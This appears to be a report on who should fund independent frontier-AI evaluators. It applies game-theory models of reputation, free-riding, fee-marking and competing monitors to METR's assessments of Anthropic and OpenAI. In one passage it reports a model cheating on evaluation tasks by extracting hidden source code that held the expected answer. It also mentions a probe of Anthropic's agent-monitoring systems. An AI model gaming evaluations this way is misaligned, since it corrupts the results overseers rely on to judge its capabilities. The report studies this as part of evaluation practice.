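# Who Should Pay Independent Evaluators of Frontier AI? Free-Riding, User Fees and Capture

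## Background: reputation, monitors and AI evaluators

Independent evaluators of frontier AI test the most capable AI models, examine the companies that build them, and report what they find. Their findings help everyone who hears them, including people who paid nothing towards the work, so it is unclear who will pay. The company being tested is the obvious candidate because it has money and a direct use for the result, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

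A recent case is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

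The news agency AP (2026) reported the headline figure on the day of release. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.) Readers of both reports did not have to pay METR.

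Evolutionary game theorists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people need to know how others behave and someone has to monitor them.

### Reputation in the donation game

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which people help those with a good reputation and later receive help from third parties because of their own. Theorists usually study it through the donation game, the field's canonical benchmark according to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026). One player, the donor, decides whether to incur a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. A donor who plays only once does better to refuse, even though helping would leave the two players better off by b − c in total (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025, *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*).

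Suppose first that two players each decide once whether to help the other, as in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*. A player who helps loses c = 1, and the other player gains b = 10. Each ends with 9 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper ends with −1 and the other with 10. Refusing is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both refuse and end with 0 each, when they could have had 9 each.

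Suppose now that players meet many different partners, that each is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any game, and that everyone else helps only players with a good reputation. A player with a good reputation who refuses to help a good recipient saves 1 but gets a bad reputation. She can recover her good reputation by helping at her next turn as donor. Before then, she can expect one turn as recipient on average, and she loses 10 in that turn because nobody helps her. A player who never helps does even worse, averaging 0 per game, while a steady helper averages 4.5, which is half of (10 − 1).

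Glynatsi and colleagues base their general analysis on this comparison. They calculate how much more a player can expect to earn over the long run with a good reputation than with a bad one. In the example, that difference is exactly b, or 10, if nobody makes mistakes. A donor should help whenever the reputation she would otherwise lose is worth more than c.

This assumes that other players find out whether a donor helped. Suppose a monitor sees only a fraction q of donors' acts and records the rest as good by default. A donor who refuses then loses 10q on average and saves 1, so helping is the better choice only if q is greater than c/b. Here, that means the monitor must see more than one act in ten. With b = 2, it would have to see more than half.

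Somebody also has to choose the assessment rule, by which a monitor turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) compares three such rules, called SCORING, MILD and STERN. The table gives the reputation that the donor receives under each.

| What the donor does | SCORING | MILD | STERN |
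|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |

SCORING is the simplest, since the monitor needs to see only whether the donor helped. Its weakness appears in the third row, where a donor who refuses a known cheat saves 1 but loses a good reputation worth 10, just as if she had refused an honest player. She can either help the cheat, which leaves cheating unpunished, or refuse and have others refuse her in turn. Nakamura and Dieckmann, whose simulations also use b = 10 and c = 1, started with a population made up entirely of players who help only those with good reputations. Under SCORING, good players lost their standing for justified refusals, the monitoring began to do harm and died away, and players who never help took over. Other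 researchers have stabilised SCORING by adding assumptions, such as more than two grades of reputation, so this failure applies to the basic version with random partners.

Under MILD and STERN, a donor can refuse to help a cheat and keep her good reputation. The rules differ only when a donor helps a cheat, which lowers her reputation under STERN but not under MILD. Both require more information than SCORING, because the monitor must know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act. Much of the literature uses other names for these rules. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, call STERN "stern judging" and use "simple standing" for a rule that gives the same verdicts as MILD.

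### Costly to gather, cheap to copy

The donation game doesn't reward players for monitoring others, even though, as Sasaki and colleagues stress, judging others takes time and effort. A player who uses the shared reputations without helping to support them does better than one who contributes.

Nakamura and Dieckmann add that information may be expensive to acquire but costs almost nothing to copy, so it would be wasteful for every player to watch every other player. They borrow the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that a society needs only enough people gathering information to supply the rest. Credit companies and online marketplaces gather it about borrowers and sellers. Such organisations are monitors. They observe behaviour at a cost and report their judgments of it to others. An information user is someone who relies on those judgments to decide whom to help, trust, buy from,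 insure or license.

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can stop non-payers from using it. A published finding meets both conditions. A finding is excludable if its holder can withhold it from non-payers, and a monitor can sell such a finding by subscription, as a newspaper does, at least until a subscriber passes it on.

Suppose a safety test costs 100 to run and would be worth 10 to each of 40 firms. Together the firms would gain 400, but no single firm will spend 100 to gain 10. The monitor could more than cover the cost by charging each firm 3. But if the monitor plans to publish the result, each firm does best by letting the other 39 pay. A firm that benefits from monitoring without paying a share of its cost is a free rider. If enough firms free-ride, the monitor becomes insolvent, meaning its income no longer covers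 the cost of its monitoring.

A piece of work can have an excludable part and a part that anyone may read. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An insurer or investor might have paid well for that evidence, but METR could not sell it because Anthropic had the power to withhold it.

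A solvent monitor can still be captured, meaning that what it tests, finds or leaves unsaid shifts to serve the interest of the party it evaluates. A captured monitor need not say anything false. It may skip a test that could embarrass that party, or run the test and not report the result. Outsiders find this hard to detect because an innocent explanation is usually available and often true. Anthropic, for example, said its redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern.

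This case also offers some evidence against capture. METR disclosed the redactions and publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which a captured monitor would probably have avoided. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

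### What an AI evaluator does

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or the organisation that runs it, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement about how much computing power it used in training. The report uses "audit" to mean doing both systematically, with deep access to non-public information.

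Few evaluators have that access. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. Some have since gained more. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a programme for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the actual terms fell well short of that level of access. One of them pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

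METR's *Updates* cover its pre-release tests of models and its reviews of companies' own risk reports. In March 2026, METR published the results of a staff member's three-week search for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows what a monitor receives and how much judgment goes into a verdict. METR had the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

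The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted such attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were discarded, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This is another example of the assessment-rule problem, in which the same observed behaviour produces very different verdicts. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared when it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

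### Who uses the findings

METR says that it publishes so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. Brundage and colleagues spell out the uses in more detail, and their account gives six kinds of information user:

- The developer, which can repair faults before they turn into costly incidents. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found problems in pre-release tests that developers then fixed.
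- Business buyers, most of whom lack the expertise to test a frontier model and would otherwise have to take the seller's word.
- Insurers, who need data on risks before they can price a policy. Some now exclude AI-related harms altogether.
- Investors, who have to worry about other companies' accidents as well, since one prominent failure can set back a whole industry.
- Governments, both as buyers of AI and as its regulators. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).
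- The public, which lives with the consequences and has little means of checking anything for itself.

As a user on this list, the developer wants an accurate account of its model's faults, early and preferably in private. Because it is also the party being evaluated, it wants a published report that reassures customers and regulators. An honest evaluator can always provide the accurate account, but it can provide a reassuring report only when the model deserves one.

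The tension can arise without a fee. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free model access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report before publication. METR understood this review to cover only confidentiality and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk based on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

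Players in the donation game also hold both positions, since each consults others' reputations and has one of its own. In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, monitors compete for fee-paying users among a large population of players, so no single player matters much to a monitor's income. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and any one that pays an evaluator is likely to supply a large share of its income. The same developer also decides what the evaluator may see.

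## Why shared monitoring goes unpaid, and the remedy of marking non-payers

If it is awkward for a developer to pay its own evaluator, the natural alternative is for everyone who benefits from the monitoring to share the cost. Evolutionary models explain why this sharing tends to break down even when every player would gain from continuing it.

### How free riders drive out the players who pay

Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, studied what happens to reputation-based cooperation when passing on a reputation is costly. In their model, players meet at random. In each round, an observer sees how a player treats her partner and chooses whether to pay to update that player's reputation and spread the news. Everyone uses the same assessment rule.

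An observer's reputation depends on how she treats her partners, not on whether she reports on others. If two players treat their partners identically, but one always reports what she observes and the other never does, they have the same reputation and give and receive the same help. The reporter ends up poorer by exactly the amount she spent on reports. The player who never reports therefore does better under every assessment rule, however valuable cooperation is. Over time the reporters die out and reputations stop circulating, so players lose nothing by refusing to help.

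That argument assumes an infinitely large population, so Suzuki and Kimura also simulated populations of 200 players over 1,000 generations. They tested the SCORING, MILD and STERN rules in turn, with an eleven-point reputation scale. When reports were free, cooperation evolved more readily the less a player gave up to help and the more often players met. When a report carried a payoff loss equal to just 1% of the benefit of being helped, cooperation did not evolve under any of the three rules.

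They also tried punishing observers who didn't report. A second observer watched the first and could lower her score if she failed to report. But reporting reduced the second observer's own payoff too, so players who skipped this job did better than those who did it, and the scheme failed. It worked only when the second observer could report at no loss to herself, which they considered unrealistic. They thought cooperation might survive where reporters mostly interact with one another, or in groups small enough for everyone to see everyone else's conduct directly.

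Sasaki and colleagues put the cost in a different place. In their model one shared monitor keeps everybody's record, and players choose whether to contribute to its upkeep. The game is the donation game with one addition, which is that a player who means to help fails by accident with probability e. There are four kinds of player:

- Paying discriminators help recipients with a good reputation, refuse recipients with a bad one, and pay k per round towards the cost of assessment.
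- Evading discriminators treat recipients in the same way but do not pay.
- Cooperators try to help everyone and do not pay.
- Defectors help nobody and do not pay.

Let x, z and w be the shares of cooperators, paying discriminators and evading discriminators in the population, and let g be the share of all players with a good reputation. The monitor judges only what players do as donors. Both kinds of discriminator do the same things as donors, so both have the same chance, G, of a good reputation. Their average payoffs per round are:

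Paying: (1 − e)b[x + G(z + w)] − (1 − e)cg − k

Evading: (1 − e)b[x + G(z + w)] − (1 − e)cg

The first term is the help a player receives. Cooperators always help her, and discriminators help her if she has a good reputation. The second term is what she gives up to help others. Both terms are the same in the two lines, so a payer's payoff minus an evader's is −k. The assessment rule affects only G and g, which cancel out, so no rule can remove the payers' disadvantage.

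Sasaki and colleagues model the population with replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below the average. The ratio of payers to evaders then falls at the constant rate k, regardless of what the cooperators and defectors do. If k is 0.3, the ratio halves every 2.3 units of the model's time.

Evaders help the good and refuse the bad, just as payers do, so cooperation need not suffer while evaders are replacing payers. But the monitor's income comes only from payers. Once the payers are gone, the monitor is insolvent, discriminators have no reputations to go by, and defectors can exploit anyone who still helps.

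### Making payment a condition of help

Sasaki and colleagues take their remedy from research on punishment. In "pool punishment", players pay into a fund before the game starts to have cheats punished, so non-payers are easy to identify. Their version splits each round into two stages. In the first, players choose whether to pay k into a central account, and the monitor marks payers "nice" and non-payers "nasty". The second is the donation game, in which the monitor judges donors good or bad. Discriminators now help only recipients who are both good and nice.

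This avoids the problem that caused the second observers to fail in Suzuki and Kimura's simulations. The account used to collect the money already shows who has not paid, so nobody has to spend anything extra to find out.

Suppose that the payment records contain no mistakes. Non-payers then get no help from discriminators and have to live on what cooperators give them. An evading discriminator receives no more than a defector does but still spends money on helping payers, so she does worse than the defector, and a cooperator does at least as badly as she does. Payers therefore need to beat the defectors. In a population made up only of payers and defectors, a defector earns nothing and a payer earns:

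(1 − e)(b − c)Gz − k

It remains to work out G, the chance that a payer has a good reputation. Under MILD and STERN she loses it only if she tries to help someone who is good and nice, and fails by accident. The share of recipients who are good and nice is Gz, so G = 1 − eGz, which gives G = 1/(1 + ez). When everyone pays, z is 1 and G is 1/(1 + e). A population of payers can therefore keep out small numbers of defectors if:

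(1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e) > k

The left side is the net gain from mutual help, reduced a little for accidents, and it has to exceed the fee. In Sasaki and colleagues' example, b = 1.5, c = 1, e = 0.01 and k = 0.3. The left side is 0.99 × 0.5/1.01, or about 0.49, so the condition holds and a payer keeps about 0.19 per round after the fee. If donors failed by accident a quarter of the time, the left side would drop to 0.3, leaving a payer with nothing after the fee.

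The table applies the model's payoff equations to this example, for a population in which almost everyone pays and the monitor uses MILD.

| Strategy | Payoff per round without payment marks | Payoff per round with payment marks |
|---|---|---|
| Paying discriminator | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Evading discriminator | 0.49 | −0.98 |
| Cooperator | 0.48 | −0.99 |
| Defector | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Marking works by removing the 0.49 that an evader could earn by using the system without paying. It leaves payers no better or worse off.

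The condition covers only a population in which almost everyone already pays. In their example, Sasaki and colleagues calculated that about 61.5% of all possible starting mixtures of the four strategies evolve towards universal payment. The rest end up as mixtures of defectors and evading discriminators, where nobody pays and nobody gets help.

Paying is hardest to establish among defectors. A payer owes the fee every round but gains only when she meets another payer, so in a population of only payers and defectors, payers must start at about 61% (the closeness to the 61.5% is a coincidence). The required share may be higher, since the model assumes that k is constant and that the monitor works equally well however few people pay. If the monitor instead had a fixed budget divided among the payers, the same equations would give a required share of about 78%.

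### What the remedy takes for granted

The scheme can work even if the payment records contain some errors. In a supplement, Sasaki and colleagues let the monitor sometimes mark a payer as nasty or a non-payer as nice. By their formula, if the monitor gets one payment mark in ten wrong, the 0.49 in the example falls to about 0.43, still well above the fee. The scheme fails only when the error rate reaches roughly 23%.

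A more serious gap is that the model omits players who pay the fee but still help non-payers with a good reputation. Sasaki and colleagues call them nonlinking discriminators. When everyone pays, there are no non-payers to refuse, so these lenient players earn the same as strict ones and can become common by chance. Evasion then becomes attractive again. In the example, if accidents are ignored, an evader saves 0.3 and loses 1.5 times the share of players who would refuse her, so evading is profitable once fewer than one player in five is strict.

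STERN offers some protection here because it gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a non-payer, but that penalty has no effect until there are non-payers to help. Sasaki and colleagues also reported preliminary results suggesting that mistakes could give strict players an advantage over lenient ones, but left the full analysis to later work.

The remedy also assumes an honest and diligent monitor. Nothing in the model stops the monitor from collecting fees and doing no work, a problem that Nakamura and Dieckmann address by having monitors compete for fee-paying users. The monitor could also extort people by threatening them with a bad mark. The scheme allows it to legitimately turn the community against someone who has done nothing wrong, purely because she has not paid.

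That changes what a reader can infer from a mark. This does little harm in the donation game, because a donor gets nothing back from the recipient and so has no selfish reason to care what sort of person the recipient is. Refusing a nasty recipient even saves her c. But an insurer or a business buyer uses reputation to predict how a product or company will behave, and the prediction gets worse if the bad marks include companies that are safe but behind on their fees.

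Combining the two marks misleads people who use them for information, so the monitor could publish them separately, as "nice or nasty" and "good or bad". But a buyer who can see that a company is good and nasty has a strong reason to buy from it anyway, since refusing would mean giving up a good product. Such buyers are the lenient players that the model leaves out. The scheme needs users who will penalise non-payment for its own sake, and commercial buyers probably won't do this unless a law or an industry rule obliges them to.

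Marking non-payers would also be difficult to apply to AI. In the model, every player both uses reputations and has one, so the monitor can threaten any free rider with a bad mark. An AI evaluator rates developers, but not the insurers, investors, governments and members of the public who read its reports, and a bad mark for non-payment would mean little to most of these readers. In practice, marking could get money only from developers, whose payments are the ones that raise the worry about capture.

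### Do people supply costly information anyway?

Players in both models care only about their own payoffs, but real people sometimes pay to inform strangers, as METR's donors do. If enough people did so, monitoring would need no special remedy.

In *Sharing Information*, Rockenbach and Sadrieh (2009) tested this with 153 students in cubicles at a university cafeteria in Erfurt. The students took turns in chains planned for seven people, and each chain had a box of 60 face-down cards. In some chains, a quarter of the cards were worth 12 points and the rest −4. In the other chains the signs were reversed, so in both cases a card chosen without knowing its value was worth zero on average. Each student drew 20 cards, decided which to keep, and learned the values of those she had kept. For each of these cards, she could then pay one point (two cents) to reveal its value to the students after her.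 She would play only once and could not gain from revealing anything.

About 61% of the students revealed at least one card, but students overall revealed only 15.1% of the cards they could have. Revealing all of them would have been best for the group. The students kept about 61% of the unknown cards they drew. At that rate, by the experimenters' formula, the first player in a full chain could save the others more than 14 points on average by spending one point to expose a card worth −12. Yet first players revealed the smallest share, about 11%. Students revealed extreme values much more often than moderate ones, so the most useful information was more likely to reach other players.

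Other experiments also suggest that people react sharply to costs as small as two cents. Hoffmann, Kittel and Larsen (2020), in *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, set up markets of three investors and six recipients that ran for at least 24 rounds. An investor could send up to 10 tokens to a recipient, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the recipient decided how much to return. In some markets, investors could then tell each other how the recipient had behaved, at a cost that varied randomly between 0 and 1 token from round to round. Even low costs reduced sharing disproportionately. Sharing fell further when investors competed for bonuses of €10 and €5, since a warning would then help a rival. Companies that test AI products for their own use face much the same choice, because sharing a finding with a competitor gives away an advantage.

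People are more willing to pay to report on someone who has treated them badly. In *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015), each participant played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with different partners, having committed in advance to cooperate in both or defect in both. After the first round, participants could pay to have the computer tell their partner's next partner what the first partner had chosen, and the next partner could then change her own move to protect herself. A majority of cooperators who had met a defector paid to report it, although they could not benefit. Reports of cooperative partners were far rarer. This pattern is useful for exposing cheats but less useful for an evaluator, because much of the work is spending weeks on a model before anyone knows whether there is something to complain about.

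Online marketplaces depend on the same kind of goodwill. Nakamura and Dieckmann cite them as a case where customers often leave no feedback because it takes extra work. In a small, unrepresentative count, Rockenbach and Sadrieh found that in December 2002 customers had rated only 78 of the 1,506 Chopin CDs on Amazon's German site and 51 of the 1,391 Mendelssohn CDs.

Incomplete ratings can still tell buyers enough about a seller when there are many transactions. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fitted a model to eBay's records in which buyers are more likely to leave a rating when a purchase teaches them something about the seller. It estimated that after 25 transactions a buyer could identify the seller's type more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings were biased. An eBay seller can make 25 sales in a week, and each buyer learns about the seller by opening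 the parcel. Frontier developers release far fewer models, and finding out whether one is dangerous takes specialists, so free-riding does more damage there.

Gazzale and Khopkar (2011), in *Remain silent and ye shall suffer*, came close to testing the marking remedy. They compared an ordinary feedback system, in which buyers could pay to rate sellers, with one in which sellers could also look up how often a buyer had left feedback. That record would expose a buyer who never contributed, much as a mark would. Buyers in the ordinary system already left enough costly feedback, especially negative feedback, to keep sellers fairly honest.

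Showing the histories led more people to leave feedback. The working-paper version of *Remain Silent and Ye Shall Suffer* reports less missing feedback and, other things being equal, more trust among buyers. Khopkar's (2008) doctoral dissertation, *Provision, Interpretation and Effects of Feedback in Reputation Systems*, also found more feedback but no increase in trust, honesty or gains from trade. Sellers used the histories to decide whom to cheat, shipping goods less often to buyers with no record of leaving feedback. Among experienced participants, honesty was, if anything, slightly lower than in the ordinary system.

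In Sasaki and colleagues' model, refusing to help non-payers is the intended penalty, and it rarely happens when nearly everyone pays. In the laboratory, some buyers stayed silent despite the threat, so sellers carried it out and trade suffered. A seller also had a selfish reason to target silent buyers, who were the least likely to report him. The experiment supports the claim that marking can raise contributions, but not the further claim that more contributions will make everyone behave better.

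Another approach is to reward people who leave feedback. *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* tested this with buyer rebates in field experiments on eBay. Larger rebates barely increased the chance that a buyer would leave feedback. But when the goods arrived late, buyers offered a rebate were significantly less likely to leave a negative rating, which suggests they were returning the seller's favour.

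## How competition for fee-paying users keeps monitors watching

Marking non-payers works only if the monitor is honest and users are willing to punish them. Nakamura and Dieckmann's model relies on neither condition. Its two monitors send reports only to paying clients, so anyone who wants the information has to buy it. The monitors compete for clients, and one that takes fees without doing the work can lose its income to the other.

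### Three kinds of player and two monitors

The players play the donation game, with b = 10 and c = 1, and each follows one of three strategies:

- Unconditional cooperators help everyone.
- Unconditional defectors help nobody.
- Conditional cooperators help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. They learn who is who from a monitor, to which they pay a fee, β.

Only conditional cooperators have a use for the reports, so only they pay for them. But the monitors judge every player, including those who never buy a report.

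Each monitor chooses its fee and the probability, q, that it watches any given act. When it doesn't watch, it invents a report. A monitor that watches less can therefore deliver as many reports as before, but more of them are worthless.

Clients discipline the monitors by voting "by hands", which means that they stay where they are and choose between the two. (Voting "by feet" would mean leaving for another community with a better monitor, which the model does not include.) Let u₁ and u₂ be a client's average payoff with each monitor after paying its fee. Monitor 1's share of the clients is then:

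v₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(u₁ − u₂)))

The number α describes how strongly clients favour the better monitor. If α is zero, they split evenly whatever the monitors do. If clients of monitor 1 do better by 0.1 than those of the other monitor, monitor 1 gets about 52% of clients when α is 1, 73% when α is 10, and practically all when α is 100.

A monitor's payoff is its fee income minus the cost of watching:

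P₁ = zβ₁v₁ − C(q₁)

Here z is the share of players who are conditional cooperators, and hence clients of one monitor or the other. The cost function C has two parameters. One, γ, sets the general level of cost, and the other, κ, sets how steeply cost climbs as observation becomes more complete. With κ = 2, the function is:

C(q) = γq / (1 − q)

If γ is 0.01, watching half of all acts costs 0.01, watching 90% costs 0.09 and watching 99% costs 0.99. Watching every act would be infinitely expensive. The cost does not depend on the number of clients, because copying a report is free.

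### Why the fee settles at 1/α

The two monitors in the model gradually adjust their fees and their observation in response to the difference between their payoffs. A change spreads if it gives a monitor a higher payoff than an otherwise identical rival, even if it lowers both payoffs.

Take two identical monitors, each with half of the clients, and let monitor 1 raise its fee by a tiny amount h. It collects h more from each client it keeps, so its income rises by zh/2. But its clients are now worse off by h, and some of them move. Where the two monitors are level, the slope of the vote-share formula is α/4, so a fraction αh/4 of the clients switch to monitor 2. Monitor 1 loses zβαh/4 in fees and monitor 2 gains the same amount. Monitor 1's lead over monitor 2 therefore changes by:

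zh/2 − zβαh/4 − zβαh/4 = (zh/2)(1 − αβ)

The fee β changes at a rate proportional to (z/2)(1 − αβ), so it rises when it is below 1/α and falls when it is above, until it reaches 1/α. A higher α means that clients switch more readily, so monitors can charge less.

The table shows what happens with α = 10 if every player is a client and monitor 2 keeps its fee at 0.10, the level the formula predicts.

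| Monitor 1's fee | Monitor 1's share of clients | Monitor 1's income | Monitor 2's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62% | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| 0.20 | 27% | 0.054 | 0.073 |

Monitor 1 would earn more by charging 0.15 than by charging 0.10. In the model, it doesn't charge the higher fee because monitor 2 would pick up the departing clients, gain even more and pull ahead.

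Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, explains that in a small population, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if no single deviant can do better than those who stick to it. This means each player maximises the difference between her own payoff and everyone else's. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, each player maximises only her own payoff. The two usually differ when there are few players, because one player's move noticeably affects the others. Ania cites an earlier result about two firms that both produce as much as they would under perfect competition. Either could raise its profit by producing less, but its rival's profit would rise further.

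A monitor with bills to pay would presumably care more about its income than its lead. *Online Appendix to "The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms"* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) gives a general formula for the margin over cost that profit-maximising firms charge when buyers' tastes vary. If the variation produces the vote-share formula above and there are n firms, the margin is n/(n − 1) × 1/α. For two monitors that is 2/α, double the fee in Nakamura and Dieckmann's model. As n grows, the margin falls towards 1/α, so two monitors that each try to stay ahead of the other charge what a very large number of profit-seeking monitors would charge.

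### How much the monitors watch

The same reasoning gives the equation for observation. Let m be the amount by which a client's payoff rises per unit of extra observation. If monitor 1 raises q by h, its clients are better off by mh, and a fraction αmh/4 of all clients switch to it. Monitor 1 gains zβαmh/4 in fees, monitor 2 loses as much, and monitor 1 bears the extra cost. With κ = 2, the rate of change of q is proportional to:

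(z/2)αβm − γ/(1 − q)²

Once the fee has settled at 1/α, the product αβ is 1 and the expression becomes:

(z/2)m − γ/(1 − q)²

How closely the monitors watch depends on how many clients there are, how much observation is worth to them, and how much it costs, but not on how strongly the monitors compete. When clients switch more readily, a small improvement attracts more of them, but each pays a proportionally smaller fee, and the two effects cancel exactly.

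For example, let every player be a client and m be 2, so one more percentage point of observation is worth 0.02 to a client. With γ = 0.01, the expression is zero when (1 − q)² = 0.01, so the monitors settle at q = 0.9. Although nobody has ordered them to do this or checked their work, they watch nine acts in ten because a monitor that watched fewer would lose more in fees, relative to its rival, than it saved.

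The equation also implies that monitoring can collapse. If conditional cooperators become rare, z falls and monitors have less reason to watch. Their reports get worse, which makes subscribing less attractive. If zm/2 drops below γ, monitors have no reason to watch at all.

### Which assessment rules keep players cooperating

Everything above assumes that clients gain from closer observation, which depends on the assessment rule. A simplified version of the model, worked out for this report, shows how competition between monitors can produce the collapse of monitoring and cooperation that Nakamura and Dieckmann found under SCORING.

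In this version, everyone follows a single monitor, and each player is a donor once and a recipient once per round. Ninety percent of players are conditional cooperators and the rest are defectors. Nobody fails to help by accident, and half of the invented reports happen to be good. The table shows a client's payoff per round before the fee.

| Share of acts the monitor watches | SCORING | MILD or STERN |
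|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Half | 3.84 | 6.04 |
| 90% | 2.32 | 7.68 |

Under SCORING, a client seen refusing a defector gets a bad reputation, and so does the next client seen refusing that client. A monitor that watches more closely catches more of these refusals and spreads the damage further, so clients do best with a monitor that makes everything up. Competition then rewards the monitor that watches less. When neither monitor watches at all, a defector in this example earns 4.50 and a client earns 4.00 minus the fee, so the clients disappear.

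MILD and STERN excuse justified refusals. They give the same payoffs in the table because this population has no donors who help recipients with bad reputations. Under both, a better monitor makes its clients richer, and they vote for it in return.

Even so, MILD and STERN kept cooperation going in Nakamura and Dieckmann's model only when monitors adapted faster than players changed strategy. Cooperation also failed when the population began with 30% conditional cooperators, but succeeded when it began with 50%.

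The stripped-down version suggests why. With a fee of 0.1 and a population of clients and defectors, clients earn more than defectors only if the monitor watches enough. It must watch about 12% of acts if nearly everyone is a client, about 24% if half are, and about 39% if only 30% are. A client gains from her good reputation only when she meets another client, so the fewer clients there are, the more accurate the reports must be. Slow monitors may not become accurate enough before their clients give up and become defectors, which raises the standard further.

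Conditional cooperators also have to do at least as well as unconditional cooperators, who can have a good reputation without paying for reports. The next table, again for the stripped-down version, compares the strategies' payoffs when nearly everyone is a client, the fee is 0.1 and the monitor watches 90% of acts.

| Strategy | MILD | STERN |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, after the fee | 8.45 | 8.45 |
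| Unconditional cooperator | 8.50 | 8.05 |
| Unconditional defector | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under MILD, unconditional cooperators do better than clients. A client's fee only lets her save c by refusing recipients with bad reputations, and she seldom meets one when the monitor is good and there are few cheats. In this example, she saves 0.05 and pays 0.1. Subscribing would be worthwhile again if the monitor watched less than 80% of acts, because more players would then have a bad reputation by mistake. STERN gives clients a second reason to subscribe, because without the reports a donor can't tell whom she will be penalised for helping.

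This fits the differences Nakamura and Dieckmann found between the two rules. STERN stabilised cooperation more easily than MILD, and a STERN monitor won when it competed with a MILD one. But STERN required the monitor to watch nearly everything, and players cooperated less under STERN than under MILD, which worked with looser and therefore cheaper observation. One probable reason is that MILD leaves room for unconditional cooperators, who help everybody and don't depend on the reports.

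Clients choose the monitor that serves them better. In this contest, that monitor had the harsher rule and charged more. Competition between monitors therefore doesn't select the rule under which people cooperate most.

### Users who stop buying reports

Unlike a donor in the donation game, someone choosing an AI product gains directly from knowing whom to trust. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) applied similar ideas to that choice. In their model, a population of developers releases safe or unsafe products to a population of users. Each user can adopt every product, adopt none, pay for a news outlet that correctly identifies a developer as safe or unsafe with probability q, or follow a free outlet whose recommendations are random.

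In one set of runs, a user gained 0.4 from a safe product and lost 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer gained 0.4 whenever a user adopted its product, and making the product safe cost it 0.2. The reliable outlet was right 90% of the time and cost a user 0.05. From these payoffs it is possible to work out when each side does the right thing:

- Paying for the outlet is better than adopting everything only while fewer than about 88% of developers are safe.
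- Making a safe product is better than making an unsafe one only while more than 62.5% of users follow the reliable outlet.

The populations therefore cycled. While many users paid for information, developers found it profitable to be safe. Once nearly all products were safe, users stopped paying the 0.05 for information and adopted every product. Unsafe developers then spread by exploiting them, which made information worth paying for again. The reliable outlet never ended up with all the users.

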